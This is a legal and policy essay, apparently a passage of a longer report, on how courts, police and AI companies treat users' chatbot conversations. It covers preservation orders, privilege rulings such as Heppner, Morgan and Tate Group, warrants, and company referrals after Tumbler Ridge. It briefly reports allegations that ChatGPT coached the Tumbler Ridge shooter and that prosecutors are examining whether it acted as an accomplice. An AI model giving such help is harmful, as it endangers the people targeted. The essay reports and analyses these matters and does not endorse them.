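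Users still got some protection. Wang required de-identification and restricted access, and the publishers ended up with far fewer conversations than they had first demanded. The sample left out Enterprise customers, so the burden fell on consumers. It also fell on people who had deleted their chats. The May 2025 order forced OpenAI to keep these chats, but none of them could have been among the 20 million, because the sample excluded deleted chats and ended in November 2024, six months before the order. Their only visible use was in the test Wang ordered to find out what OpenAI's deletions had removed, and the publishers' motion redacts the results.

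The preservation order had no visible benefit for safety teams either. OpenAI told users in June 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the chats it was keeping under the order. Its account of the case describes privacy measures at length and mentions no safety use. In principle, a team investigating a suicide or an attack in August might want to read a conversation that the user deleted in June. But users had asked OpenAI to delete these chats, and the court had ordered it to keep them for a copyright case, so reading them for another purpose would have needed a separate justification.

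Project Giraffe did more for oversight than any of the court's orders. OpenAI took real conversations, removed personal details, measured how often a model did something it shouldn't and built a filter to stop it. Legal risk may have encouraged this work, since some of the tests date from May and June 2023, shortly after the Times wrote to complain about OpenAI's use of its articles. The project is now the publishers' main proof that OpenAI could search its logs. They also want the tests OpenAI ran after they sued, but the court has so far declined to order OpenAI to produce them. OpenAI has withheld as privileged some related material prepared at the direction of its outside lawyers. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that engineers should measure such faults only under legal supervision, or should avoid building a tool that makes old logs searchable. Either choice would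 make it harder for a safety team to learn what a model has been doing.

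## United States v. Heppner and the dispute over privilege for AI chats

In the Times case, Wang and Stein weighed users' privacy against the value of the evidence. Courts don't do this weighing when a privilege applies, so its holder can withhold a document even if it would decide the case. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation, is weaker because the other side can still get some of that material by showing a substantial need. On 10 February 2026, federal judges in New York and Michigan each ruled on whether these protections could cover a person's chats with an AI, and they reached opposite results on work product.

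In the New York case, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation, he used the public version of Claude to work on his defence without being told to by his lawyers. He entered information he had learned from them, prepared reports on possible factual and legal arguments, and later shared the contents with them. FBI agents searched his home around the time of his arrest that November and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until Judge Jed Rakoff ruled.

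### No lawyer, no secrecy, no request for advice

Rakoff applied a three-part test. The communication must be between a client and an attorney, the client must have intended to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice. He found that the documents failed at least two parts and perhaps all three.

Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff thought this was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make anything privileged either. Quoting the law professor Ira Robbins, he added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and faces discipline for breaking them.

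The point about word processors is correct but limited. A client's notes for a meeting with her lawyer can be privileged even if she typed them online. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*, Heppner's lawyers relied on this principle when they compared the chats to an agenda that a client jots on a legal pad before seeing counsel. Rakoff rejected the comparison because Heppner had first shared his notes with a third party, which made confidentiality the main issue.

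On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which he read as allowing the company to collect users' inputs and Claude's outputs, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic could disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited Stein's January ruling that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they had voluntarily shared with OpenAI. But Stein was deciding whether the publishers could see de-identified conversations under a protective order, so his remark gives little support to a conclusion about whether one named man's chats were confidential.

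Rakoff called the third part of the test a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". Since they had not directed him to use it, Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors tested this, Claude answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This reasoning is the weakest part of the opinion, because a disclaimer is poor evidence of what a user wanted, and a man who has Claude help outline his defence presumably wants something close to legal advice. The weakness probably didn't affect the result, because advice from Claude would still not have been advice from a lawyer.

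Heppner's lawyers said the documents included information they had given him. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The footnote may matter more to ordinary clients because, on that view, a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a chatbot and asks for a simpler version may lose the privilege in the letter.

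### Work product without a lawyer

Rakoff held that the work product doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and so covers material that lawyers prepare or ask others to prepare. Heppner's lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own, and that the documents had affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when he made them. Rakoff said he disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a party's own preparations without requiring a lawyer's direction. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) called this part of his ruling surprising.

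The criminal setting affected the ruling. In civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) expressly covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative". A criminal rule similarly exempts documents that a defendant makes while preparing his defence, but only from the government's requests in pretrial discovery. Rakoff held that this exemption did not apply to Heppner's documents because agents had taken them under a search warrant. Prosecutors can therefore use a warrant to obtain documents that they could not have obtained through discovery.

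### The courts that protected the chats

The Michigan ruling concerned Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a suit against Gilbarco and Vontier. The companies demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, rejected the demand. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. He held that a litigant waives work product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He agreed with Warner that the companies' theory would abolish the protection "in nearly every modern drafting environment".

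Lawyers now quote the phrase about tools more than the rest of the order, which gave several other reasons for the same result. The companies had filed their motion after discovery closed, and Patti also thought the material was irrelevant, or at best not worth the burden of producing. He did not decide whether attorney-client privilege could cover her chats, but he cited a case holding that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives that privilege, a holding close to Rakoff's.

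On 30 March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave a fuller argument in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado discrimination case brought by another self-represented plaintiff. She pointed out that the committee that amended Rule 26 in 1970 had meant to protect parties' own preparations as well as their lawyers'. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer. That separation cannot arise for someone without a lawyer, who is both party and advocate.

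She also answered the argument that the provider's terms defeated confidentiality. Google can access millions of people's messages, but she doubted that everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited confidentiality. In a 2010 case about police searches, a federal appeals court had held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a provider. She thought the case for confidentiality was arguably stronger for chatbots, because many are designed to engage people and invite them to share sensitive information. According to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, another court adopted her reasoning in *Tym v. Cerno* "at this time and for this case only".

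Two state courts followed in June. In New York, Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed a subpoena that would have made OpenAI hand over the chats of John Recchio, who was defending himself in a business dispute. New York law protects material prepared solely for litigation, but the subpoena also covered any chat that mentioned the plaintiffs or the disputed company, and some of those chats may have had other purposes. Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the whole subpoena without discussing that possibility or OpenAI's terms.

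Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court was more careful the day before, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. He read the disputed ChatGPT conversations privately and protected most of them. According to the National Law Review, he ordered the plaintiff to produce a few pages that were not work product. Foley & Lardner reported that he also made the plaintiff disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT, including documents it had received under the protective order.

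*Tate Group* conflicts most directly with *Heppner*. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) points out that the user was a principal of the company, neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant. Baker Donelson thinks the critical distinction in these cases is whether the user is both party and advocate. That fits *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* but not *Tate Group*. The wording of the rules seems to explain the difference better. Texas's rule protects material prepared "by or for a party", much as the federal civil rule does, whereas Rakoff applied a doctrine that judges had developed case by case.

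None of these decisions binds other courts. When Baker Donelson counted at least eight opinions in roughly four months, no appeals court had reviewed any of them. Heppner's case might give an appeals court the chance. A jury convicted him on 7 May 2026, according to the Justice Department's updated case page, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025). Kelly (2026), in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, reported in October that the court had postponed his sentencing indefinitely and that he was said to be planning an appeal.

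The law firm Saiber (2026) thought the privilege ruling might face significant challenges on appeal. But the appeals court may never need to decide whether Rakoff was right, because a mistake about evidence does not overturn a conviction if it did not affect the verdict. According to Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER*, Rakoff had suggested that the documents could be problematic if used at trial.

### Disclosure to whom?

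Typing into an online chatbot discloses the text to a company that may store it and whose staff may be able to read it. The phrase "tools, not persons" fairly describes the software but leaves out the company that runs it.

Lawyers have continued the argument in print. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, criticised *Heppner* in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. An article published by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association defended the ruling on the ground that generative AI does function as an interlocutor. Whether AI is an interlocutor matters when a court asks whom Heppner wanted advice from, but it matters much less to confidentiality, which depends on what people at Anthropic could do with the text.

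Disclosure also waives attorney-client privilege more easily than work product protection. A client can waive privilege by telling almost any outsider, apart from people who help the lawyer give advice. Work product stays protected unless the disclosure reaches an opponent or makes that substantially more likely. Heppner's text had reached Anthropic, but prosecutors got it from his home, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Anthropic gave it to them. A court could therefore consistently hold that a chat with a public AI tool is not privileged but is still protected as work product. Rakoff denied work product protection because no lawyer had been involved, and his reasoning on that point did not depend on Anthropic's terms.

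It is harder to say whether Anthropic counts as an outsider or as a carrier like an email company. Rakoff's best evidence that it is an outsider is its right to train on chats and to disclose them voluntarily in a dispute, since a client doesn't expect either from a company that only delivers her messages. Anthropic's storage of the chats is weaker evidence, because email companies store messages too.

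A protective order can set another test. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb, kept its confidential files on his own drive and gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to them. The protective order in the case required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting such files to an AI tool. Tillman said he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submission (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Under *Morgan*, Tillman might still have a good work product claim over the sessions in which he broke the order.

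### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the plumbing firm has threatened to sue its bookkeeper and she has hired a lawyer. Without telling him, she asks her chatbot to list the weak points in her defence. She is in Heppner's position, except that her case is civil. The first row of the table shows her prospects in federal court, and each later row changes one fact.

| Fact changed | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
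|---|---|---|
| None | Unlikely, on Rakoff's reasoning | Good claim under Rule 26(b)(3), though Rakoff's reasoning points the other way |
| She uses a business account with confidentiality terms | Better claim to confidentiality, but still no lawyer in the chat | Waiver is harder to show |
| Her lawyer told her to use the chatbot | Possible, if the chatbot counts as the lawyer's agent | Strong, even on Rakoff's reasoning |
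| She has switched training off | Slightly better claim to confidentiality, but still no lawyer | Little change |
| She has no lawyer | None, since there is no lawyer for her to consult | Protected in *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* |

A business account overcomes only one of Rakoff's objections, and Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) noted in March that no court had yet ruled on whether such an account makes a difference. Turning off training does even less, because Rakoff relied on collection, training and disclosure together, and the setting affects only training.

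Whether a lawyer directed the client to use the AI could matter most. Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. But Heppner's chats would still have been subject to the privacy policy that Rakoff thought incompatible with confidentiality, and he did not explain how a lawyer's instruction would fix that problem. A cautious lawyer would therefore direct the client's AI use and also pay for a business account.

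Prompts that lawyers write themselves are safer from disclosure. In May 2025, the court in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a dispute over song lyrics, protected lawyers' investigative prompts and the resulting outputs, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

None of these changes would protect the bookkeeper's 9 March question about fake suppliers. She asked it before any dispute began, and she was not preparing for a lawsuit or seeking legal advice. The Missouri student who asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him would have the same difficulty. Even the most generous of these rulings leaves most of what people confide to chatbots unprotected.

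Protection can also end when AI helps to produce evidence. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a Connecticut magistrate judge ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used to narrow down the documents for her report. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a later ruling, in which a district judge held that the prompts an expert's team uses to choose documents are part of the basis for the expert's opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts. Experts therefore have reason to keep their logs. The bookkeeper has a duty to keep hers too, because a work product claim lets her withhold a relevant chat but not delete it.

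### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a much broader protection. In June 2025, while the company was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, he wrote on X that the case showed the need for something like an "AI privilege". He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

Legislatures could create a privilege for AI chats, and Federal Rule of Evidence 501 allows federal judges to develop new privileges. The Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), reasoning that patients will not speak frankly without confidentiality and that the public benefits when they get treatment.

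There is a reasonable case for extending privilege to AI chats. People ask chatbots the questions they would put to a doctor or lawyer if they could afford one, and companies design the products to encourage this. The existing law also favours people with money, whereas a privilege for every user would apply whatever their account costs. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her order would bar the use of most free or cheap AI tools with confidential documents, and that litigants without lawyers probably couldn't afford the alternatives.

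Robbins argued, in an objection Rakoff adopted, that a privilege belongs to a relationship with someone who owes duties. Unlike a doctor, a chatbot has no licence that it could lose for betraying a confidence. A legislature could impose equivalent duties on AI companies. Without those duties, a privilege for AI chats would give the companies the benefit of professional confidentiality while leaving them free to train on what their users said.

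The privilege also probably would not make people more candid. The Court in *Jaffee* assumed that patients hold back without protection, but enormous numbers of people have confided in ChatGPT without any privilege. Its main effect might be to hide evidence that would have existed anyway. That could change if cases like Heppner's make users more guarded.

Chats are evidence about the product as well as the user, so it matters who would hold the privilege. If the user held it, a family suing over advice given to their son could waive it on his behalf and use the logs, but people harmed by a user could not. Such a privilege might have hidden the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which a judge ordered released in the victims' suits against OpenAI, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If OpenAI could assert the privilege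 itself, it could withhold evidence of its own product's faults. OpenAI would be among the main beneficiaries of Altman's proposal, though the proposal may still be sincere.

### Safety review of a privileged chat

An AI privilege would also have to allow for the provider's safety review of chats. If a chat stays privileged only while no outsider reads it, a review could end the protection. The bookkeeper's chat about fake suppliers fell just below the threshold for human review, so it would stay privileged, but a slightly more alarming chat might lose its protection without the user knowing. Raising the threshold would keep more chats privileged, but reviewers would miss more of the dangerous ones.

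Medical confidentiality could be a model for solving this problem. Nurses and records clerks can see a patient's file without ending its confidentiality, and the Supreme Court noted in *Jaffee* that the privilege must sometimes give way when only a therapist's disclosure can avert serious harm. A statute could provide that automated scanning, human safety review and emergency warnings do not waive an AI privilege. It would also have to cover engineers who reread old chats to find what a classifier missed, and outside researchers who check the company's work. Otherwise a company could reasonably refuse them access on the ground that it would expose its users.

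Safety flags and reviewers' notes are harder to deal with. If they are privileged because they describe a privileged chat, an injured person may never learn that the provider had a warning. If they aren't, the notes could reveal what the user said.

A narrower law would avoid much of this. It could stop prosecutors and opponents from using a person's chats about legal or medical problems against that person, while leaving the same chats available for safety review and for claims against the provider. Prosecutors could not have used Heppner's defence notes against him, and OpenAI would still have to produce evidence about ChatGPT. Users would still lose some privacy when other people sued the provider, so courts would need to limit who could read the chats.

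### What providers gain by promising not to look

Even without a new law, the rulings give providers a reason to change their terms. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's policy in ruling against Heppner. The parties in *Morgan* may put confidential documents into an AI tool only if the provider's contract bars training on them, limits disclosure to third parties and allows deletion on request. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, according to Baker Donelson, the court barred parties from uploading even non-confidential discovery material to open AI tools but permitted closed ones.

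Tillman's case shows why a customer might pay for a provider's promise to delete data. The Kansas order required him to certify that he could delete Airbnb's confidential information from the AI tool. He told Airbnb he could erase his own folder but could not "independently certify" what OpenAI kept in its retention and backup systems. A provider's promise to delete everything promptly, or never to store it, would make that certification easier. Spencer Fane advises clients that commitments against training and controls on retention strengthen their case against waiver. Zero data retention is the most complete promise of this kind, and lawyers handling confidential information have good reason to ask for it.

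How much this harms oversight depends on exactly what the provider must promise. Morgan proposed a clause that would have kept confidential documents off any platform whose terms allowed internal human review. Dominguez Braswell did not adopt it, and her own clause does not stop a provider's staff from reading a chat for safety. But her clause requires a contract that forbids storing or using inputs to improve the provider's model, which might rule out training a safety classifier on flagged chats. The contract must also forbid disclosure to third parties unless it is essential to delivering the service, and a voluntary report to the police is not essential. The right to delete on request has no exception for a chat the provider is investigating.

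She was writing for one employment case and probably had none of this in mind. The risk is that providers will copy such terms into their standard business contracts, where they would apply to customers who aren't involved in a lawsuit.

Courts could reduce the risk by considering each of a provider's practices separately. Training on a client's chats and voluntarily giving them to an opponent are good reasons to doubt that the chats are confidential. Storing them briefly for a safety team with restricted access is a much weaker reason. As long as judges consider these practices together, a provider's lawyers can't be sure that even a limited safety review won't hurt customers' privilege claims, so their safest option is to promise that nobody will read the chats.

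## Police access to chats and companies that report their users

The most useful chats in a criminal case are often ones that no privilege could cover, like the bookkeeper's question about fake suppliers. Florida prosecutors say they have such chats in their case against Hisham Abugharbieh. Zamil Limon and Nahida Bristy, doctoral students at the University of South Florida, went missing on 16 April 2026. Police arrested Abugharbieh, Limon's 26-year-old roommate, eight days later, and in May a grand jury indicted him for murdering both. He has pleaded not guilty, and what he typed and why remain allegations until trial. WUWF's *Roommate accused in killing of two USF doctoral students pleads not guilty* (2026) gives 3 November 2027 as the trial's start date.

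### What the questions could prove

Court TV's *Suspect in USF students’ deaths asked Chat GPT for advice* (2026) reproduces a dated list of questions from the prosecutors' motion to hold the suspect without bond. The table pairs some of these questions with the inference a prosecutor might draw and an answer the defence might give.

| Date | Alleged question to ChatGPT | Possible inference | Possible answer |
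|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | What happens if a human is in a black garbage bag in a dumpster; then, "how would they find out" | He was planning to hide a body | The question names nobody |
| 15 April | Whether a car's identification number can be changed, and whether he could keep a gun at home without a licence | He was preparing a crime | People ask both for lawful reasons |
| 19 April | Whether his neighbours would hear his gun | He had used a gun or meant to | Prosecutors say the students were stabbed |
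| 23 April | What "missing endangered adult" means | He was following the search | A worried roommate might look it up |

State Attorney Suzy Lopez told FOX 13 that the questions show premeditation (*USF murders suspect being arraigned Monday*). She has to prove premeditation for first-degree murder. It would also support her office's case for the death penalty, because the office has given notice that the killings were cold, calculated and premeditated. A Florida judge can impose a death sentence if eight of twelve jurors favour it.

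Only the questions from before 16 April can be direct evidence of planning. The question about the garbage bag is the most damaging, mainly because of the receipts and the way Limon's body was found. Prosecutors say Abugharbieh ordered duct tape and trash bags in the preceding week, and police found the body in a black trash bag after using data from his car to choose where to search.

The motion quotes his questions but summarizes ChatGPT's reply on 13 April only as saying that it "sounds dangerous". That may be enough for a bail hearing. According to the Office of the State Attorney, 13th Judicial Circuit's *State Attorney Suzy Lopez and Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier Announce Public* (2026), two of the attorney general's prosecutors have also joined the case to decide whether ChatGPT was "an accomplice to murder". The summary won't be enough for that inquiry, because any accusation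 against OpenAI would depend on what the model answered.

Defence lawyers have begun to challenge this use of chats. Levenson, in *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations*, describes the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht for starting what became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. After calling 911, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Prosecutors called this an attempt to create an innocent explanation. His lawyer, who moved to exclude some of the chats, said the government was asking jurors to "read a man's mind through a search bar". IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) reported that he was convicted in November at a retrial, after the first jury split 10 to 2. A frightened man who really had dropped a cigarette could have asked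 the same question, so the chat alone could not have settled the matter.

### Searching the device

Court TV reports that search warrants revealed the activity on Abugharbieh's phone. WUSF's *What to know about how the suspect in the killing of 2* (2026) reports that three days after prosecutors filed the list, an OpenAI spokesman said the company was still looking into the reports. His statement suggests that investigators got the chats without OpenAI's help. A phone is usually an easier source than the company because one search can produce chats, shopping receipts and location data, and the owner may consent to it.

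The device is also the only source when a suspect runs a model locally. Murtuza found that Ollama and LM Studio keep logs and other data in predictable folders under the user's home directory, so an examiner who knows the folder names can check for them quickly. The third program, llama.cpp, has no standard location. Users choose where to put its files, so an examiner may have to search the disk for the distinctive format of the model files. Murtuza assumed the suspect hadn't encrypted the whole disk or shredded files, so a more careful suspect might leave nothing readable.

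### A warrant for the company's copy

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when US providers of email and similar services must or may hand over customers' data. Section 2703, which covers government demands, lets investigators get basic account details, such as a name and payment records, with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. To get the text of messages, they generally need a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. The Act's wording still lets investigators get some stored content without a warrant. In United States v. Warshak (2010), the email decision that Dominguez Braswell drew on in *Morgan*, a federal appeals court held this unconstitutional for email, and large providers have since required a warrant as standard practice.

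Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a prompt counts as a communication under the Act even when only software answers. This is not obvious, because Congress wrote the Act long before anyone had a chatbot. But for more than twenty years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although a computer is at the other end. She would therefore require a warrant for the model's replies as well as the user's prompts. The argument is persuasive, and users have another reason to hope that courts accept it. The Act also restricts what a provider may volunteer to the police, and that restriction wouldn't apply to chatbots if the Act didn't cover them.

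For now, police access to chats depends heavily on company policy. OpenAI discloses content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, whereas xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Although xAI's policy lists subpoenas, the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Courts have not settled whether the Constitution itself requires a warrant for chats. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for records they voluntarily give to a bank or a phone company. In 2018 it declined to extend that rule to detailed records of a phone's location. Several lawyers told Levenson that chatbot users have no expectation of privacy, but a chat about an illness seems closer to an email than to a list of dialled numbers. However, the *Warshak* court left room for a different result where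 a provider announces that it will monitor its customers' messages. AI companies do announce this, so safety monitoring could weaken users' protection against the police, just as it could endanger a privilege.

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data, based on papers unsealed in Maine. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as U.S. v. Hoehner. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts and the replies. The agents asked OpenAI whose account had produced these exchanges, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet.

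In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) thought this warrant was narrow enough because long, unusual replies would point to a single account. She worried about broader ones. Police investigating an arson could ask a search engine company for everyone who had looked up the address, which could include party guests and a pizza driver as well as the arsonist. A similar warrant for chatbot logs would cover every account used to ask about fake suppliers that spring, including that of the plumbing firm's bookkeeper, whom nobody yet suspected. Warrants of this kind for phone locations grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored the data and could no longer answer them. In March 2026, shortly before the Supreme Court heard argument about location warrants in *Chatrie*, Pfefferkorn doubted that any outcome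 would settle the question for AI.

OpenAI still receives few demands for a company of its size, though the total rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025. The 309 comprised 224 requests for account details, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests. OpenAI disclosed account details for 307 accounts and content for 84. It complied with 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the 10 emergency requests, so it doesn't seem to hand over data whenever an officer says the matter is urgent. These figures exclude national security demands, which the law lets OpenAI report only as a range, 0 to 249. They also exclude the users OpenAI reports on its own initiative. A spokesperson declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it had reported.

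### When the company goes to the police

Section 2702 of the Act generally forbids a provider to disclose the contents of messages. The most relevant exception lets a provider tell the authorities what it knows if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that the provider came across inadvertently, but it fits poorly when the provider used a classifier to search for such chats. Companies must report child sexual abuse material they find. The Act permits but doesn't require them to report threats of violence.

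OpenAI used this discretion in the case of Darren Zhou, whom Waldvogel and De Vynck describe. According to a police affidavit, he had been telling ChatGPT since March 2026 how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted police in Palm Beach County in May. They identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts. Zhou pleaded guilty in August to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's report is hard to object to because the texts showed that he was already acting on his obsession, though OpenAI couldn't have known about them.

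In a less clear case from September, a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and police arrested her for making written threats. She has said she used Claude as a diary, according to a headline cited by Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* They point out that some threat laws require the threat to reach, or at least be visible to, another person. Whether words typed only to a model meet that requirement is a separate question from whether Anthropic was right to report them.

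### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, wrote that the system flagged her chats several times and that employees debated telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone. On 10 February 2026, she shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them children, and then killed herself (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

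In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that human reviewers had considered a referral but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers may well have applied the rule correctly, since the attack was almost eight months away and so not imminent in the ordinary sense. Detection had worked, at least for the first account, and the fault was in the threshold for referral.

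OpenAI had by then changed its threshold for referring accounts. It no longer expected a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that it would have referred the banned account under the new rules. She wrote that OpenAI had worked on these rules with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of the work came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught the case by reviewing the accounts it had banned under the old rules, but she doesn't mention any such review. OpenAI also learned of the killer's second account only after the police named her.

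Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked for this kind of review. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that he wanted the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI can do this only for chats it still has. A company that deleted flagged conversations as soon as a reviewer closed the case would protect people it had flagged by mistake, but could no longer correct a decision not to report.

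O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the classifiers' thresholds. The government wanted more, and in June it introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the killer, a much more serious accusation than failing to report her. The prime minister promised action that fall (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. The company has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C.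 privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

### What companies tell users about reporting

Cheon and colleagues proposed eight criteria for when a company may justifiably report a private conversation that no authority has asked for. They started from the principle that a company should use a chat only to answer the user, and any other use needs a justification. They borrowed conditions from US rules that let doctors, therapists and email providers break confidentiality, and added some of their own. A report can't be justified unless it meets the "required" criteria. The "presumptive" ones allow narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and the "recommended" ones only strengthen protection.

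In October 2026 they collected the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and three of them independently assessed 27 documents.

| Criterion | Strength | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
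| Decision based on facts, made by a human, with the deciding factors published | Required | OpenAI describes human review; nobody publishes the deciding factors |
| Police only for risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI |
| Minimum information handed over | Required | Microsoft promises "limited information"; the others set no limit |
| Separate control on using the chat to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
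| Notice of the procedure in advance, and to the user afterwards | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure; nobody promises notice afterwards |

OpenAI has the best policy only if its April 2026 safety notice prevails over its privacy policy, and it hasn't stated whether it does. The notice limits reports to imminent and credible risks to others. The privacy policy, updated in September, still reserves the right to share data with governments to protect property or deal with violations of OpenAI's terms. If the bookkeeper's chat about fake suppliers had reached a reviewer, OpenAI would have had no ground to report her under the notice, but might have had one under the privacy policy. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to property as well as to people, so it could more easily apply to her chat.

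The study is based on published documents, so it can't show how reviewers actually decide. The evaluators were also its authors, though they agreed unanimously on 41 of 48 judgments. Cheon and colleagues' most contestable demand is that companies publish the facts that trigger a report, since a user planning an attack could learn what to leave out. But anybody could guess the main facts, such as a named target or a newly bought gun, and the researchers don't ask companies to publish the detection algorithm.

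### The therapist's duty

US law has faced a similar problem with therapists. In 1969 a patient at a university clinic in California told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

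Cheon and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior for a narrow duty on AI companies, modelled on therapists' duty to warn under *Tarasoff*. The comparison works for a case like Zhou's, with months of explicit threats against one woman, but less well for Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan. A therapist knows the patient, can ask another question, and may have only a few dozen patients, whereas an AI company's reviewer sees a stranger's text. A therapist's duty to warn is also an exception to a duty of confidentiality, which AI companies would lack if the law imposed only the duty to warn on them.

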